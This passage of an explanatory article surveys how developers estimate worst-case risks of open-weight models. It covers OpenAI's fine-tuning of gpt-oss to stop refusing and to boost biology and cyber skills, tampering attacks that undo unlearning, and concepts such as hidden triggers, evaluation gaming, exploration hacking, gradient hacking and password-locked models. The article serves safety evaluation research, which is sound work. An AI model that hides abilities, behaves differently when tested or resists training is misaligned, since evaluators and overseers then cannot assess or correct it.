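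No one has shown how accurate these forecasts remain when an opponent designs data to defeat them. Chen and colleagues selected flawed examples that an AI monitor predicted a safety reviewer would miss, but they did not design those examples to mislead the forecaster. An opponent with access to a similar forecaster could try several datasets and submit one with a low predicted risk. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that risk scores for individual examples could help attackers as well as defenders.

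Even a forecaster that accurately predicted benchmark results would miss hidden triggers like the one Qi and colleagues trained into GPT-3.5 Turbo. The benchmark's questions would not activate these triggers, so a forecaster trained on the results would learn to classify models that contain them as safe.

These forecasts are most useful to someone who can inspect the data before training, such as a company adapting a model or a provider screening its customers' fine-tuning jobs. A developer that publishes a model's weights never sees the data other people will use, so it has no dataset to base a forecast on.

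## Fine-tuning for harm before release to estimate the worst case

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights doesn't know what data other people will fine-tune it on, but it can make the most dangerous variant it knows how to make and measure that one. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, its pair of open models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, although a determined attacker would modify the model.

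### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of over a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, they applied OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to a nearly finished version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

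The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to search the web while working on specialist problems. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a practice system, and kept the professional-level challenges for testing.

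They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", a danger level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
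| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | one point higher | about the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | lower | no clear difference |
| Troubleshooting experts' own protocols | lower | clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | about the same | 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web access |
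| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | lower | not compared |
| Simulated computer networks, without hints | both 0% | not compared |

The released model's score can greatly understate what the model can do after fine-tuning. On the long-answer test about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused, while the fine-tuned variant exceeded the approximate expert score of 20%. Refusals affected the other main biology tests much less because most of their questions were harmless, though they covered skills that an attacker would need.

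Cybersecurity training barely improved performance. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity challenges, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained variant scored slightly higher on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. Most of its failures had general causes, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. None of the other methods that Wallace and colleagues tried, including training on a stronger model's successful attempts, added more than four percentage points.

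An attacker could also just try more often. Wallace and colleagues modelled the chance of solving a challenge at least once in $k$ tries as

$$1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on one try and $\alpha$ allows for repeated tries failing in similar ways. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public source code for flaws might be able to afford that, but someone breaking into a live system would risk being noticed.

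### The release decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field even after this training, according to OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card. Wallace and colleagues say that their results, along with other considerations, contributed to the decision to release the model. They expected the release to advance the biological abilities of open models only slightly.

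The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much danger gpt-oss added. Those models had no malicious fine-tuning, so their worst-case scores would be higher than those in the comparison. A developer using this comparison to decide whether a release adds danger would therefore err toward caution.

The comparison with o3 leaves a smaller margin for error. On the external biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss variant did about as well as o3 on average, and OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Because High is a judgement rather than a score on any of these tests, nobody can say how many points separated gpt-oss from that level.

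Comparing each release only with what is already available can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each of ten releases scored three points above the best earlier open model, each would seem to add little, but the last would score 30 points above the best open model before the first release. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

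### Open models released in 2026

At least one developer of open models, Thinking Machines, ran a similar test in 2026. It released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, and the smaller Inkling-Small in July. Its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests and tested the variants on biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and cybersecurity tasks. The variants gave no help beyond what existing open models could provide, and this was part of the company's case for releasing the weights. The post describes the result without giving scores.

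This test resembles the first half of OpenAI's. It shows what the models could do once they stopped refusing, but the company doesn't describe any training to improve their abilities in those fields. If such training would have raised the variants' scores, those scores underestimate the worst case.

In August, the Chinese developer Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 during two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By the end of that month, the start-up Abliteration had published a version of the model without refusals. In guidelines published in November, Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI called worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before releasing weights (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Their account of the GLM-5.3 release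 mentions safety evaluations but not adversarial fine-tuning.

Ordinary refusal scores would have been a poor substitute for such a test. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports StrongREJECT scores between 98.0% and 99.8% for nine open and closed models, on a scale where higher is safer. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, scored 98.5%. Yet The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. For tasks like these, an attacker would have no refusals to remove, and the danger depends on what the model can do.

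### How one variant can stand in for the rest

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the logic of these tests. The developer replaces the people it is worried about with a "bounding adversary", a team at least as capable as they are. If $c(\theta')$ is the ability of a variant in some dangerous field, $\mathcal{V}_t$ the set of variants that outsiders could make with the methods known at time $t$, and $\theta^*$ the developer's own most capable variant, the claim is

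$$\max_{\theta' \in \mathcal{V}_t} c(\theta') \le c(\theta^*) + m,$$

where $m$ is a safety margin.

If outsiders could also have made $\theta^*$, the developer's search shows only that their best variant would be at least that capable. To conclude that they couldn't do much better, the developer also needs evidence that its team had more skill, data and computing power than they do. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. OpenAI's team was a plausible stand-in for most attackers in 2025. It may not have been for a government or a rival laboratory, though an organisation that can train its own models has less need of gpt-oss.

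Tse and colleagues point out that even if most attackers are weak, a developer has to plan for the strongest one who might publish a variant of the model for others to download.

### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

A tester's own attacks give a useful upper estimate only if they work at least as well as attacks the tester hasn't thought of. Che and colleagues tested part of this assumption in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight unlearning methods, which are meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge. They saved eight versions from each method and added one public model, for a total of 65.

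They attacked each model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model by altering its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the best version from each method. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would score 25%.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
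|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

After circuit breaking, prompts alone elicited almost none of the knowledge, but tampering restored most of it. TAR resisted tampering best but again damaged the model, lowering its conversation score from 0.78 to 0.12.

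The paper claims that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning can undo the unlearning, although its appendix lists some runs of 25 and 50 steps. The main point still holds, because a single step raised accuracy by over 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Like Qi and colleagues' tests of TAR and RepNoise, this suggests that such methods hide much of the knowledge without removing it.

Che and colleagues then used the prompt attacks to represent attacks that nobody has invented yet. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. For 60 of the 65, fine-tuning also did at least as well as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had not seen.

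These 65 models are weaker evidence than 65 independent models would be, because all of them came from one original model and most were versions saved during the same eight training runs. Che and colleagues also ran similar tests on nine models trained to refuse or comply. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation between the results of the two methods.

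An attack that gives a good upper estimate doesn't necessarily predict which models are most vulnerable. The gentler kinds of tampering, including benign fine-tuning and deleting weights, correlated more clearly with the success of prompt attacks. Three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in success across all 11 attacks, which suggests that many of the attacks exploit related weaknesses. Che and colleagues also used sets of four attacks to predict the success of the worst prompt attack on each model. Including tampering attacks in the set raised the correlation modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83.

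These results support using fine-tuning to estimate what people could do with prompts. OpenAI had the harder task of determining whether one fine-tuned variant is at least as capable as the variants other people will make. In the paper, LoRA worked better on some models and full fine-tuning on others, so taking the better result for each model gave a more reliable upper estimate than using either method alone. A developer that tries only one method could easily miss a more capable variant.

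The results also carried over poorly from one test to another. Scores on the UK AI Security Institute's private test of biological ability had a correlation of 0.64 with WMDP scores. After Che and colleagues controlled for that relationship, how well most kinds of tampering worked on WMDP did little to predict scores on the private test. Most of OpenAI's biology tests were harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks it cared about, so its conclusion also depends on results carrying over from the substitutes to the real tasks.

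### When fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability

Even a skilled team can underestimate a model's capabilities if the fine-tuning doesn't bring them all out. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, whose work Redwood Research discusses, identifies a key assumption behind each of several kinds of evaluation.

| Kind of evaluation | What the evaluator has to rule out |
|---|---|
| Testing the model as it is | Evaluation gaming: the model detects the test and behaves differently |
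| Testing after reinforcement learning on the task | Exploration hacking: the model never tries the strategies that training would reward |
| Testing after supervised training on examples like those in the test | Gradient hacking: the model reasons in ways that stop training from changing it as intended |
| Examining how the model works internally | Not yet known |

OpenAI relied mostly on reinforcement learning, so the relevant problem is exploration. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that already succeeds, so it has nothing to strengthen if the model never succeeds. This can happen without any deception by the model. No model could complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints, so training directly on tasks that hard would have taught little.

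If a model doesn't explore enough during training, one remedy is to show it examples of success first. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful attempts at easier challenges, it didn't improve. This is some evidence that its low cybersecurity scores reflected a lack of ability, not just a failure to explore.

Gradient hacking would require a model to understand in detail how training changes it, which makes it an unlikely explanation for low scores in today's tests. Redwood Research is more concerned about ordinary failures:

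- The best strategy for a model may not be the human one. In RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training a model to imitate people could make it worse.
- Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a developer may not be able to afford enough of them.
- A model that underperforms only on rare tasks raises the average training error very little, so training may not correct it.
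- Some abilities may develop without direct training. A model might learn to work on a problem for a month by extending skills that it learned on shorter tasks, and developers may have no practical way to train the longer skill directly.

If a model has an ability it isn't showing, a small amount of training may be enough to reveal it, just as a few examples can remove refusals. People can also suggest strategies the model hasn't tried. Researchers can check their methods on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If fine-tuning recovers the ability without the password, the method works on at least that kind of hiding. But this check works only for abilities that researchers can already see with the password, and a model that underperforms without having been trained to may respond differently.

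OpenAI's best reply is that it tried several methods and most added little. Using more compute at answer time didn't raise the biology scores either. But the same team made all these attempts, with similar data and fairly simple tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets, better software around the model or further pretraining might have raised the scores.

OpenAI looked for signs that more biology data would help. It had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a similar closed model. With refusals removed, the two models did about equally well on biology, so restoring the data may not make much difference. But O'Brien and colleagues filtered data much more heavily to keep knowledge out of a model, so this result is little evidence of how well their kind of filtering works.

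### Ability and tendency

The score of OpenAI's biology variant estimates how capable at biology a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss, so it doesn't predict how a typical variant will behave. A company that trains gpt-oss to answer questions about its products will probably get a model that is worse at biology and refuses more often than OpenAI's variant.

Training for the worst case also reveals less about a model's tendencies than about its abilities. A model's ability limits how much a given amount of training can raise its scores, which is why OpenAI's cybersecurity training achieved so little. But almost any model can learn to comply, so very different models get similar worst-case refusal scores. Similarly, training a model to lie would show that it can learn to lie, but not how often it lied before or how often other variants will.

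If the test shows that the most capable variant can't do serious damage even when it always complies, the developer doesn't need to know which variants will refuse. This argument works only while the model's abilities stay below the dangerous level. Above it, the developer would have to rely on safeguards that survive fine-tuning, or keep the weights private. Thinking Machines expects to have to change its own approach as its models get closer to the most capable ones.

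### Better methods after release

Even a correct estimate can become too low, because the set $\mathcal{V}_t$ grows as training methods improve. If a developer allows a margin of ten points and better methods raise the score outsiders can reach by four points a year, outsiders will exceed the margin in the third year. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a team to substitute for the whole machine learning research community.

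As a remedy, it suggests forecasting how methods will improve and repeating the test as they do. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can restrict access if the new results are worse. A developer that has published the weights can only apply the lesson to its next model and warn people who need to prepare, so it needs a larger safety margin at release. How to set that margin is an open question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it remains unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering.

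Estimates of how much danger a release adds may stay accurate for longer than estimates of absolute danger. Methods that improve gpt-oss would also improve newer open models, and an attacker would normally start with the best one available. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that by August 2026, GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, ahead of leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A better way of training gpt-oss for cyberattacks would now add danger only if the result were more useful to an attacker than a variant of GLM-5.3.

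Outside researchers could check how well an old estimate has held up if they knew the methods, budget and date behind it. OpenAI published only a general description of its training and kept the fine-tuned variants private so that attackers couldn't use them. Other teams can run their own attacks on gpt-oss and compare scores on the public tests, but they can't repeat OpenAI's procedure exactly.
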